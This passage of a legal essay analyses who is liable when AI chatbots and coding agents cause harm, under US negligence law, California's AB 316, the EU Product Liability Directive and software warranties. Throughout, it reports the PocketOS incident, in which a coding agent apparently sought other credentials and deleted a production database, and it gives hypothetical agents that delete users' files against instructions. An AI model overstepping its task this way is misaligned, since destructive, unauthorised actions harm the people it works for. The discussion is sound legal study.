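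The chatbot may not have been stochastic. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution*, published on Mondaq, that it may have followed a script. If so, every customer who asked that question probably got the same wrong answer, and one employee could have found the mistake in a minute. If it was instead a language model that got the policy right 9,999 times out of 10,000, the finding of carelessness would need much more support.

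*Moffatt* has little weight as precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided it on written submissions, and in an email to other academics the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It is compatible with *Walters*, because Riehl had good reason to doubt ChatGPT, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt an airline about its own fares. Air Canada also already had the right answer to compare with the chatbot's.

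### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. The governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, as the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The bill became section 1714.46, which limits OpenAI's defences in the chatbot injury suits. It also applies to companies that only use an AI system, so it would cover an airline.

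The statute leaves the rest of negligence law in place. The claimant still has to prove carelessness, and the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity.

A developer can't defend itself by saying that the model deleted a database on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the tendency to do so. Both arguments can apply to the same event, and judges will probably have to separate them case by case. The argument that the behaviour was unforeseeable is hardest to make for a developer that has published a violation rate for it.

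### Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction rule

Walters's negligence claim failed partly because he had no evidence about what a careful developer does. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule under which some claimants would not need such evidence. A claimant who showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could find the developer careless without further proof.

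Ramakrishnan offers two main definitions of such a malfunction. A model malfunctions if it behaves much as a person would, in a way that would be a serious crime or intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud) if a person did it. It also malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation that its user or other people hold. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself meets both definitions. Ramakrishnan also mentions a third possible definition, behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions. This definition would bring back the problem that Geistfeld sees in the products-liability malfunction doctrine.

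The rule allows an inference of carelessness but doesn't require one. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably been careful.

His main argument is that an egregious malfunction is itself strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have detected or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He expects that most victims could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but that the cost and uncertainty of the search would lower their settlements and might stop some from suing.

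The other argument concerns expert witnesses. Knowledge about frontier models is concentrated in the companies that build them, and former employees of those companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations. Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of them still own shares or options in their old employers. The testing organisations also depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, and academics have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. He doesn't present evidence that any expert has refused to testify, but *Walters* shows how much it can help a developer when its expert's testimony goes unanswered.

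One objection is that claimants who don't need to prove carelessness will stop looking for it, and the public will learn less about how developers manage risk. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make injured people bear the burden of producing that information. He also expects claimants to keep looking for carelessness, because evidence of bad conduct can increase damages. The Raines' lawyers, for instance, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

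### A rare lapse by a carefully tested model

The rule is less convincing when careful developers' models also malfunction now and then. Suppose 1 developer in 10 is careless, and a careless developer's agent destroys data in 1 session out of 10,000. If all the agents have the same number of users, the chance that a given loss came from a careless developer is

$$\frac{c\,r_1}{c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0}$$

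where $c$ is the share of developers who are careless, $r_1$ is the violation rate of their agents and $r_0$ is the rate of the careful developers' agents. The result depends heavily on how much difference care makes:

| Rate for a careful developer's agent | Chance that the developer was careless |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 53% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 18% |

If care reduces the rate a hundredfold, Ramakrishnan's inference is sound. If care only halves the rate, most losses come from careful developers, and a loss alone is poor evidence of negligence. In that case, the traditional rule from the falling barrel of flour wouldn't apply, because it requires an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. Nobody has published figures showing which row best fits coding agents.

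A careful developer could still win under Ramakrishnan's rule by showing the jury its tests, its safeguards and its response to earlier incidents. But it would have to go to trial, or pay to settle, over an error it may have had no reasonable way to prevent. Under the stronger version of the rule, it would also lose any case where the evidence was evenly balanced. The developer holds nearly all the records, which makes that result easier to defend.

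A jury might also treat a measured violation rate as proof that the developer knew its agent would hurt someone. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In *Walters*, Cason distinguished knowing that errors are possible from being careless, and a judge applying Ramakrishnan's rule could explain this distinction to the jury.

The PocketOS deletion fits his definition based on safety expectations better than the one based on crimes. A person who knowingly used someone else's credential to destroy a company's data would probably be committing a crime. But the agent seems to have treated the volume as part of staging, and a contractor who honestly made that mistake would be more careless than criminal. The safety expectation is clearer, since a developer who assigns a routine task in staging expects the production database to survive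 it.

Crane would also have trouble establishing a duty of care. Negligence law generally protects people from purely financial loss only if they have a special relationship with the defendant, as Moffatt had with Air Canada. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gaps a "remedial black-hole problem" and wants courts to fill some of them by imposing new duties on AI developers. In one of his examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without causing damage, but the company has to spend money protecting itself. PocketOS was in a fairly similar position after Railway restored the data. Crane would probably need both the new duty and the malfunction rule to succeed against Anthropic, with which PocketOS may have had no contract.

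### How jurors divide the blame

Ramakrishnan's rule would leave more of these decisions to juries, and some jurors may blame the AI itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant judged two of four short scenarios, including one in which an AI system deletes important business data. Participants divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user, and the AI.

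Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36.3%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. They did so in 37.1% of the judgments about the data loss and 9.5% of those about a harmful weight-loss plan. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking and gave none to the company that deployed it.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants had started with the same division for a leaked manuscript, but reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

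| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| All of the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share scaled up | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| More to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In most states, a victim's compensation falls with their own share of the fault. A victim who lost $100,000 would be entitled to $90,000 under the second row and $75,000 under the last. A few states still deny any compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

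The study calls this "blame leakage". If the deployer should take on the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. But that figure includes people who scaled up the remaining shares, which seems reasonable. If such scaling isn't counted as leakage, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%.

In the final round, a live calculator showed participants how their percentages would affect the compensation. Some saw rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. These participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross the threshold.

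Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their whole award from any company or person who carelessly deployed or used generative AI. This would help when courts shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because courts subtract the victim's share first.

Real jurors hear evidence, listen to lawyers and argue with each other, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a trial. The experiment also measured how people divide fault, not how low an error rate must be before they call a developer careful. But the risk to someone like Crane is plausible. PocketOS was both the victim and the user, so a jury could assign it more blame for either reason, and Cursor's lawyers would point to the token left in an unrelated file.

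## The EU test: the safety the public is entitled to expect

A claimant who can't prove carelessness may do better in the European Union. Under Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, courts will judge a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show that the maker could have behaved better.

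The Directive applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covered only products launched before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap. Models launched earlier, such as Claude Opus 4.6, stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them. A software update can be a substantial modification, so a coding tool might come under the new rules when it switches to a new model with new hazards.

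Software is a product under the Directive even if customers only reach it over the internet, but a service is not. The EU Court of Justice hasn't yet decided how to distinguish the two. The European Law Institute, an independent research organisation whose earlier proposals influenced the Directive, suggests in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) asking who is using the software. Someone who drives their own car is using a product, while a taxi passenger is receiving a service. For software, the Institute would look at who chose it, who decides when to run it, who types the input and who checks the output. It concludes that a companion chatbot is clearly a product, which would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. A coding agent probably is too, although its commands can run before the customer has checked them.

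### One standard instead of three categories

European courts consider all the circumstances and ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than using the US categories. Neither Crane's own belief that he was protected nor the small print in Cursor's documentation would settle the question.

The expectation concerns safety, not usefulness. When an agent ignores an instruction to answer in haiku, nobody is less safe. Most instruction violations don't affect safety either, so they can't make a product defective under the Directive, however often they happen.

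The European Law Institute says that a single flexible standard makes results hard to predict. A claimant may not need to examine a model's code or compare it with a correct version, because a court can look at how the software behaves. But software errors are constant and largely unavoidable, and the standard does not require absolute safety, so national courts will have to decide how much error is too much. The Institute also considers it unsettled whether courts may compare a product's risks with its benefits, the question on which Burton and Hickinbottom disagreed in the English cases about blood and hip implants.

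Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, cites Hans Claudius Taschner, who helped draft the 1985 directive and thought that weighing risk against utility favours producers. In his view, a manufacturer that can't make a sufficiently safe product shouldn't sell it. Under Article 7(3) of the new directive, a product isn't defective for the sole reason that a better one exists or arrives later. Rimkutė reads the word "sole" as allowing a safer alternative to count alongside other evidence. Railway's 48-hour delay would therefore not prove that its earlier API was defective, but a claimant could use it to help show that customers were entitled to expect more.

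The US categories also persist in European thinking. Rimkutė recommends that courts first ask whether something went wrong in manufacture, since consumers can expect almost full conformity with a safe design. A court that did so would again have to choose whether to judge the single output or the whole model. The choice would matter less, though, because a claimant who lost on manufacture could continue the same claim under the general standard.

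### Learning, foreseeable use and control

Article 7(2) lists circumstances that courts must consider, including the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Recital 32, part of the preamble that guides interpretation of the articles, explains that designing a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" doesn't free its manufacturer from liability when that behaviour harms someone.

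This sentence in the recital comes about as close as any of these laws to a rule for stochastic models, but a developer could argue that it doesn't apply. It follows a sentence about products that learn after release, whereas the weights of a model like Opus 4.6 stay the same while people use it, so a strange command comes from a tendency the model had at launch. A claimant could reply that the legislators had a broader reason: people legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. That reason applies equally to a model that was unpredictable from the start. On either reading the claimant still has to establish a defect, so the recital mainly stops a developer from using unpredictability as an excuse.

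Courts also have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The legislators' examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. A developer who approves an agent's 201st command without reading it resembles the machine operator, and a teenager who uses a chatbot without a parent's consent is an even clearer case of foreseeable misuse. Another listed factor is the foreseeable effect of other products used together with this one. Cursor could easily have foreseen that its customers' agents would have access to cloud services with delete commands.

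The manufacturer's continuing control is probably the most important factor for hosted models. The Directive treats a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and courts can assess its safety as of the moment that control ends. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers keeps control while the service is running. The safety people are entitled to expect can therefore rise after launch, and the developer has to meet the higher standard.

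A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but under Article 11(2) this defence fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on it by arguing that a deletion command didn't exist when it released the model. It is less clear whether the defence fails for weights that customers download and run themselves, since the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

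Finally, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts have to consider any failure to do so. The legislators had smoke alarms in mind, but a filter sold to block dangerous agent commands is similar. Rimkutė thinks the wording almost implies that a failure amounts to a defect. If courts agree, a filter that stops 99% of dangerous commands could be defective because of the other 1%, which is close to the "perfection tax" that Geistfeld criticises in US law. But such a failure is only one of several factors, and a court could reasonably find that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect filter.

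### What a warning can't do

Warnings have helped defendants in the United States. ChatGPT's disclaimers were part of the reason Walters lost to OpenAI, and Linda Black couldn't use the malfunction doctrine because a manual mentioned burns. In Europe, neither kind of notice would be enough by itself to avoid liability. According to recital 31, a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product", because the standard is what the public is entitled to expect.

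Warnings still have some effect. Article 7 includes a product's labelling and instructions among the circumstances to be considered, and the European Law Institute considers the role of warnings not entirely resolved. It is useful to distinguish warnings that let users avoid the danger from those that don't. If a vendor tells users to remove production credentials from any folder its agent can read, and explains how, many of them will be safer, but telling them only that the agent sometimes ignores instructions does not reduce the danger.

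A public standard also avoids a difficulty in Geistfeld's proposal, which is that a pedestrian never sees the warning given to a car's buyer. What the public knows can still matter. If nearly everyone knows that chatbots get facts wrong, a court may decide that people aren't entitled to expect perfect accuracy. But the word "entitled" also allows a court to decide that people deserve better than they have learned to expect.

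Contract terms protect developers even less than warnings do. Under Article 15, no term can exclude or limit a company's liability to the injured person.

### How a claimant can prove a defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 eases this with several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. To obtain disclosure, the claimant only has to present enough to make the claim plausible. The defendant may have to compile documents from information it already has, so a court could order a developer to list earlier deletions by its agent. A court probably couldn't use this rule to order the developer to rerun the session that caused the damage a thousand times, because that would produce new evidence. But the claimant could ask for the session's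 complete input and have an expert rerun the session, provided the model was still available.

Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This includes failing to equip a product to keep logs where the law requires them. Rimkutė distinguishes three situations. A breach that actually makes the product unsafe establishes the defect directly. A breach of a relevant rule without proof of that effect only raises the presumption. A voluntary standard, as most engineering standards are, is just one of the circumstances to consider. The EU's AI Act sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and separate duties to report incidents, but an ordinary coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system.

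If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Rimkutė gives the example of a drone with a known navigation fault that crashes into someone's property.

Article 10(2)(c) contains the presumption that matters most for a single bad output. It applies if the claimant shows that "an obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes. Rimkutė compares the rule with res ipsa loquitur and adds the example of a cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates into its owner.

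The Directive's presumption of defect resembles the US malfunction doctrine, but it is better for claimants in some respects. A European court has to presume a defect, whereas a US jury may infer one. The Directive also doesn't require the claimant to have lost the product or to rule out other causes, so a claimant in Millentine Coates's position wouldn't have failed merely because she still had her car. But she would have had to prove that the airbags went off without a reason.

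### What the product should never do

The Directive doesn't define "malfunction". The European Law Institute observes that applying the presumption requires some initial understanding of what the product should never do, and expects the presumption to help where proper and improper operation are easy to tell apart. A bottle, clearly, should never explode, but language models can do so many things that it is much harder to list what they should never do.

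"Never" here means that the product should not do something, even if its maker expects that it occasionally will. A bottler knows that a few bottles will explode, but an exploding bottle is still a malfunction. Likewise, an output isn't proper just because the developer knows the model will sometimes produce it. The presumption should depend on whether people can recognise the output as one the product should never produce.

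A chatbot that tells a user to kill himself meets this condition fairly easily. No legitimate purpose of a companion chatbot calls for such a reply, developers' own rules forbid it, and it is foreseeable that some users will be in distress. The Institute is more cautious and leaves national courts to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot won't encourage suicide, though they would probably decide that it is. The presumption is less useful when the harm builds up over months of sympathetic replies, none of which is plainly wrong on its own. The Raines' claim is partly of this kind, and for that part their lawyers would have to rely on the general standard and show that the whole pattern of replies was unsafe.

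The family would also have to prove causation. The Institute considers this difficult because the user's own act directly causes the harm, and other factors, such as bullying, may have contributed. How much that matters depends on national law. The presumption about typical damage could help the family, since the risk of suicide is what makes such encouragement dangerous.

A wrong medical fact raises a preliminary problem, because the Directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *Krone*, the EU Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The Institute would apply the same rule to an AI system that merely displays someone else's advice. In its example, a social media user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistypes the time it should stay on the skin as eight hours instead of eight minutes. The Institute wouldn't hold the platform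 liable for the burns if its AI only showed the post, but it considers the developer liable, as the manufacturer of a defective system, if the AI generated the recipe itself.

The distinction makes sense, but the Institute's conclusion about the generated recipe seems hasty. Elsewhere in its analysis, it warns that damage alone doesn't prove a defect. A wrong number in a recipe looks just like a right one to anyone who doesn't already know the answer. Most people also know that chatbots get facts wrong. A single wrong fact from a general chatbot is therefore probably not an obvious malfunction, though the model could still be defective if it made dangerous mistakes too often.

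The public is entitled to expect something different from a specialised product, but that doesn't necessarily change whether the product is defective. The Institute discusses an app that examines photographs of skin and tells a user with cancer not to worry. Suppose the app misses 5 melanomas in 100 and a typical family doctor misses 15. The app looks acceptable if courts may weigh risks and benefits, but if they may not, a patient whose cancer it missed can argue that people who use a cancer detector are entitled to have it detect their cancer. Publishing the 5% figure wouldn't settle the question, because recital 31 says that warnings and other information can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

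A broken user instruction is harder to classify, because the user has written down what the agent should never do. The Directive's standard is the safety the public is entitled to expect, so one person's rule can't create a safety expectation alone. If a user forbids an agent to open files whose names begin with Q, opening one isn't a malfunction under that standard. A rule against deleting family photographs, however, matches what anyone would expect. If the agent deletes them anyway, the instruction is useful evidence, mainly because it rules out the explanation that the user wanted the deletion.

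Even so, the malfunction may not be obvious. An agent that is asked to rename one file and deletes 10,000 photographs has plainly malfunctioned. But if a user asks an agent to free up disk space while keeping everything important, and it deletes a folder called "old", the mistake may be understandable.

### Whether a low rate rebuts the presumption

Suppose a developer accepts that its agent's deletion of the photographs was an obvious malfunction, but proves that this happens only once in 10 million sessions. A bottler couldn't rebut the presumption with a similar figure, because the rarity of exploding bottles would only confirm that the one that exploded was different from the rest. The developer, though, would argue that all copies of its model are identical, and that a model that fails so rarely is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

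That answer has some force if the model is the product, but accepting it would make the presumption of little use for software. It would help claimants only in cases about poor models, which they could often win anyway. But rejecting the answer would make the developer liable for every obvious malfunction, however rare. The wording of Article 10 doesn't settle the matter, and the EU Court of Justice will probably have to.

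### When proof is too difficult

Article 10(4) contains a broader presumption for technically complex cases. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure. Machine learning is one of the Directive's examples of a complex technology. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties exist, but doesn't have to prove them or explain how the AI system works.

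Article 10(4) lowers the standard of proof. The legislators note that national law often demands a high degree of probability. If an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that an agent's training gave it an abnormal tendency to delete files, a court that requires near certainty would normally reject the claim. Under the article, 70% should be enough. The rule makes much less difference in countries where claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not.

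A lower standard of proof helps when facts are missing, but it can't settle every dispute about a stochastic model, because some aren't about facts. For example, both sides may agree that an agent destroys private data in 1 session out of 10,000 but disagree about whether the public is entitled to expect a lower rate.

### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. As Rimkutė explains, the EU Court of Justice held in 1997 that this depends on the most advanced knowledge that was reasonably accessible, not on what the manufacturer itself knew.

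Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests of an agent, sees no deletions and releases it, but the agent destroys data once in 10,000 sessions. The developer may honestly have believed that the agent was safe, but 30,000 realistic tests would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem. The defect was discoverable, so the defence should fail.

The defence is more plausible for a new kind of failure with a trigger that nobody had thought to test. The claimant would reply that the general danger was well known, even if this trigger wasn't. Everybody in the industry knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and it would be odd to treat each new way of doing so as an undiscoverable defect. The relevant knowledge can also include what researchers learn while the product is under the manufacturer's control. A developer that has hosted a model for a year probably can't rely on the defect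 having been unknown at launch.

### Who could claim for the deleted database

If the PocketOS deletion happened in the EU with a model launched after the new rules began, a court might well find the agent defective. But that finding would make almost no difference, because only natural persons can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. They can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and for the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss doesn't count by itself.

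| Who lost something | The loss | Result under the Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | An outage and a weekend of emergency work | No claim, since PocketOS is a company |
| A person who runs a car-rental business in their own name | Booking records | No claim, since the data was professional |
| A renter who found no car waiting | The price of another car | No claim, since the loss is purely financial |
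| A private user whose agent deletes family photographs (hypothetical) | The cost of recovering them | A claim, unless the user can get them back for free |

The condition in the last row comes from recital 20, under which losing data doesn't automatically cause a material loss if a backup exists or the company restores the data. Railway's recovery of the PocketOS database would therefore have removed much of the claim even if the data had been private.

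The European Law Institute also finds it odd that people can claim for damage to property they use for both work and private life, but not for damage to data they use for both. If a defective agent overheats and ruins a freelancer's laptop, the freelancer can claim for the laptop, but not for a contact list on it that includes both friends and clients.

Where a claim is possible, the injured person can choose among several defendants. Cursor would be liable as the manufacturer of the agent, and Anthropic could be liable as the manufacturer of a component if the model itself was defective. Each would owe the full compensation even if the other was partly to blame. Anthropic could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from Cursor's design. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes such companies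 as liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### What national laws can change

An EU directive is an instruction to member states, which must turn this one into national law by 9 December 2026. In general, nobody can sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone. If a state is late, an injured person there has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the wording of the national law allows.

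Article 3 prevents states from making the rules stricter or more lenient, but similar cases can still have different outcomes in different states because national law determines the ordinary standard of proof, the calculation of compensation and much of causation. States can also restrict the development-risk defence. They may keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the Commission by the same December deadline, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if they can justify them. A state that excluded it for AI agents would make developers liable even for defects that nobody could have found.

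States can also help businesses like PocketOS outside the Directive. Rimkutė cites *Moteurs Leroy Somer*, in which the EU Court of Justice allowed states to create equivalent national rules for professional property. Without such rules, businesses have to rely on contract law or prove fault.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to connect fault with an AI system's output. The directive would have accompanied the new Product Liability Directive. It left national law to define fault and decide which losses to compensate, so companies could have used it wherever national law let them claim.

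Under Article 4 of the proposal, a court would presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if three conditions were met. The defendant had to have breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred. The breach had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the output. And the claimant had to prove that the output led to the damage. For AI systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

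Randomness makes this link especially hard to prove. Suppose a vendor carelessly omits a confirmation step that would have reduced its agent's violations from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 50,000. The step would have prevented four out of five violations, but a victim can't show that theirs was among them. A court that requires near certainty might reject every victim's claim. With the presumption, an 80% chance that the omission caused the violation should easily have counted as "reasonably likely".

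The Commission's example of a relevant breach was a failure to comply with a duty to limit where an AI system operates, followed by damage outside those limits. This fits PocketOS well, because the agent's task was in staging and the damage was in production. By contrast, a failure to file documents with an authority wouldn't have triggered the presumption. Crane would still have had to prove that Cursor or another company was at fault, though with a high-risk system he could have used a refusal to disclose evidence to help prove this. The proposal would have solved only part of his problem, but it would have been more useful to him than the Product Liability Directive.

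The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025). The US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that his criticism may have influenced the Commission, but argues that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*, supports that view, recording that the Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary and wanted it rejected.

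Axel Voss, the member responsible for the proposal, warned of a "Wild West" approach to liability, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal later, on 6 October 2025. The Parliament's legal affairs committee then considered taking the Commission to court, but an overwhelming majority voted against it, which MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* attributes to solid centre-right opposition.

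### Proposals for a replacement

In September 2024, before the withdrawal, the European Parliament published a study that recommended a different law, a regulation on software liability in general that would apply in every member state without transposition. The study also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended that the rules cover general-purpose AI.

Andrea Bertolini, a law professor, went further in a July 2025 study for the Parliament. He found the existing rules, including the Product Liability Directive, inadequate for complex and opaque AI systems, according to CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. He called for harmonised strict liability, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). The study criticised the withdrawal because national rules would probably diverge, but considered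 the withdrawn text worse than no law at all.

The effect of strict liability would depend on whether the claimant still had to prove a defect. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Under a rule like that, an operator would pay for the harm its system caused, and a court wouldn't need to decide whether the output was a defect or an expected error. Operators would also pay for some errors that no one could have prevented, and would presumably pass the cost on to their customers.

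Incidents involving AI agents revived the debate in the autumn of 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies behind an AI product. Some of the recent harm occurred during testing, before commercial release, when there may not yet be a product on the market to call defective.

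A week later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the Parliament were split over bringing the rules back. One Green member argued that "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The Product Liability Directive already covers the charger and the damage it does to the house, but not a company's deleted database. A new law would have to cover that kind of loss to help a business like PocketOS.

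## Contract warranties and the conformity of software

Product liability law in the United States and the European Union mostly does not cover the bookings and working time a company loses because of a coding agent. The company's best hope may be the contract it accepted when it signed up. A contract can make a wrong output a breach even if nobody was careless or hurt, but it can also exclude nearly everything the company could otherwise claim.

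### Warranties in American sales law

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law on commercial transactions. Its Article 2 covers sales of goods in every US state except Louisiana and recognises several kinds of warranty.

A seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample, if this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A seller's statement that an AI agent "holds every deletion until you approve it" would be an express warranty, while calling it "the smartest agent in the world" is sales talk.

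The law adds a warranty of merchantability when the seller regularly deals in goods of that kind. Merchantable goods are fit for their ordinary purposes and would pass without objection in the trade. The standard is ordinary quality, so an agent that breaks instructions about as often as its competitors is probably merchantable.

A warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. For example, a hospital might tell a vendor that it wants an agent to work unattended on live patient records. A vendor that recommends its agent for that job may breach the warranty even if the agent is good enough for ordinary programming.

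Sellers can exclude both implied warranties with conspicuous wording that mentions merchantability, or usually by selling the goods "as is". Many software contracts put the disclaimer in capital letters to make it conspicuous. An express warranty is harder to exclude, because a disclaimer has no effect where it contradicts one. Sellers can also cap the damages they pay, unless the cap is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Courts rarely find a cap unconscionable when it applies to a business's financial losses.

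Whether Article 2 covers software depends largely on how the customer gets it. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit held that software is a good, much as a recording of music is. For contracts that mix goods and services, courts usually ask which predominates. A customer of a hosted agent never receives a copy of the model, so courts are more likely to call the arrangement a service. If they do, Article 2's implied warranties don't apply, but the vendor's express promises still bind it as ordinary contract terms.

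### Software that everyone expects to have bugs

Courts have long accepted that working software contains errors. Saphena wrote programs for Allied Collection Agencies, a debt collector, and some still had faults when the companies ended their relationship in February 1986. In *Saphena Computing v Allied Collection Agencies*, reported in 1995, the Court of Appeal reasoned that supplying software is a process that includes testing and correction, and that a buyer shouldn't expect the programs to be right first time. Saphena was entitled to a reasonable time to fix the faults, and Allied had ended the work before that time was up.

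This reasoning works well for a repeatable fault like Cursor's bug in its read-only Plan Mode, which a programmer can correct while the customer waits. It works badly for a rare destructive output, because the loss is complete before the vendor knows there is anything to repair. Training the model further might make another deletion less likely, but nobody could quickly confirm that it had.

A supplier has only a limited time to fix defective software. Red Sky sold a London hotel a system called Entirety to manage its reservations and check-ins. After months of trouble with the system, the hotel rejected it in 2007 and bought another. In *Kingsway Hall Hotel v Red Sky* (2010), the High Court found that Entirety was neither fit for its purpose nor of satisfactory quality, and awarded the hotel roughly £110,000.

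In its standard terms, Red Sky promised only that the program would provide, in all material respects, the functions described in its operating documents, and it excluded other promises about quality and fitness. The judge held that these exclusions were written on the assumption that the customer had studied the documents before buying. Red Sky hadn't supplied them, and the hotel had relied on Red Sky's advice instead. The judge added that the exclusions would in any case have failed the reasonableness test that English law applies to standard terms between businesses.

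M.A. Mortenson, an American contractor, suffered a worse loss and had much less success with its claim. It used Timberline's software to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital in December 1993. The program repeatedly displayed the same error message, and Mortenson later found that its bid was $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known about the bug since May and had sent a corrected version to some of the affected customers.

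The licence that came with the software limited Timberline's liability to the licence fee. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington held that the licence was part of the contract and that the limit was not unconscionable. The court presumed that such a clause between businesses was a fair way to allocate risk. That presumption makes sense for a risk neither side can estimate, but Timberline knew enough about this risk to warn Mortenson of it.

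### A warranty against known hidden defects

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, approved in 2009, proposed that anyone who supplies software for payment should warrant that it contains no material hidden defects that the supplier knows about. No contract term could exclude this warranty. The principles also cover agreements that only give access to software, so they would apply to a hosted model. They aren't law, though a court may follow them. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly objected before the vote.

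Timberline's bug would probably have breached this warranty. Timberline knew about it, it could make a bid wrong by millions, and an ordinary customer wouldn't have found it by testing.

A model's violation rate is harder to bring under this warranty. A developer that has measured one broken instruction in 10,000 sessions knows of a tendency, but may not know when the model will break an instruction or what it will destroy. If the developer publishes the rate, the tendency is no longer hidden. The warranty would matter most where a vendor has identified a specific trigger and not disclosed it. Nothing public shows that Cursor knew before April 2026 that its agent tends to search for other credentials when one fails, but if it had known, it would have had to disclose this or stop the agent from doing it.

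### What AI vendors promise

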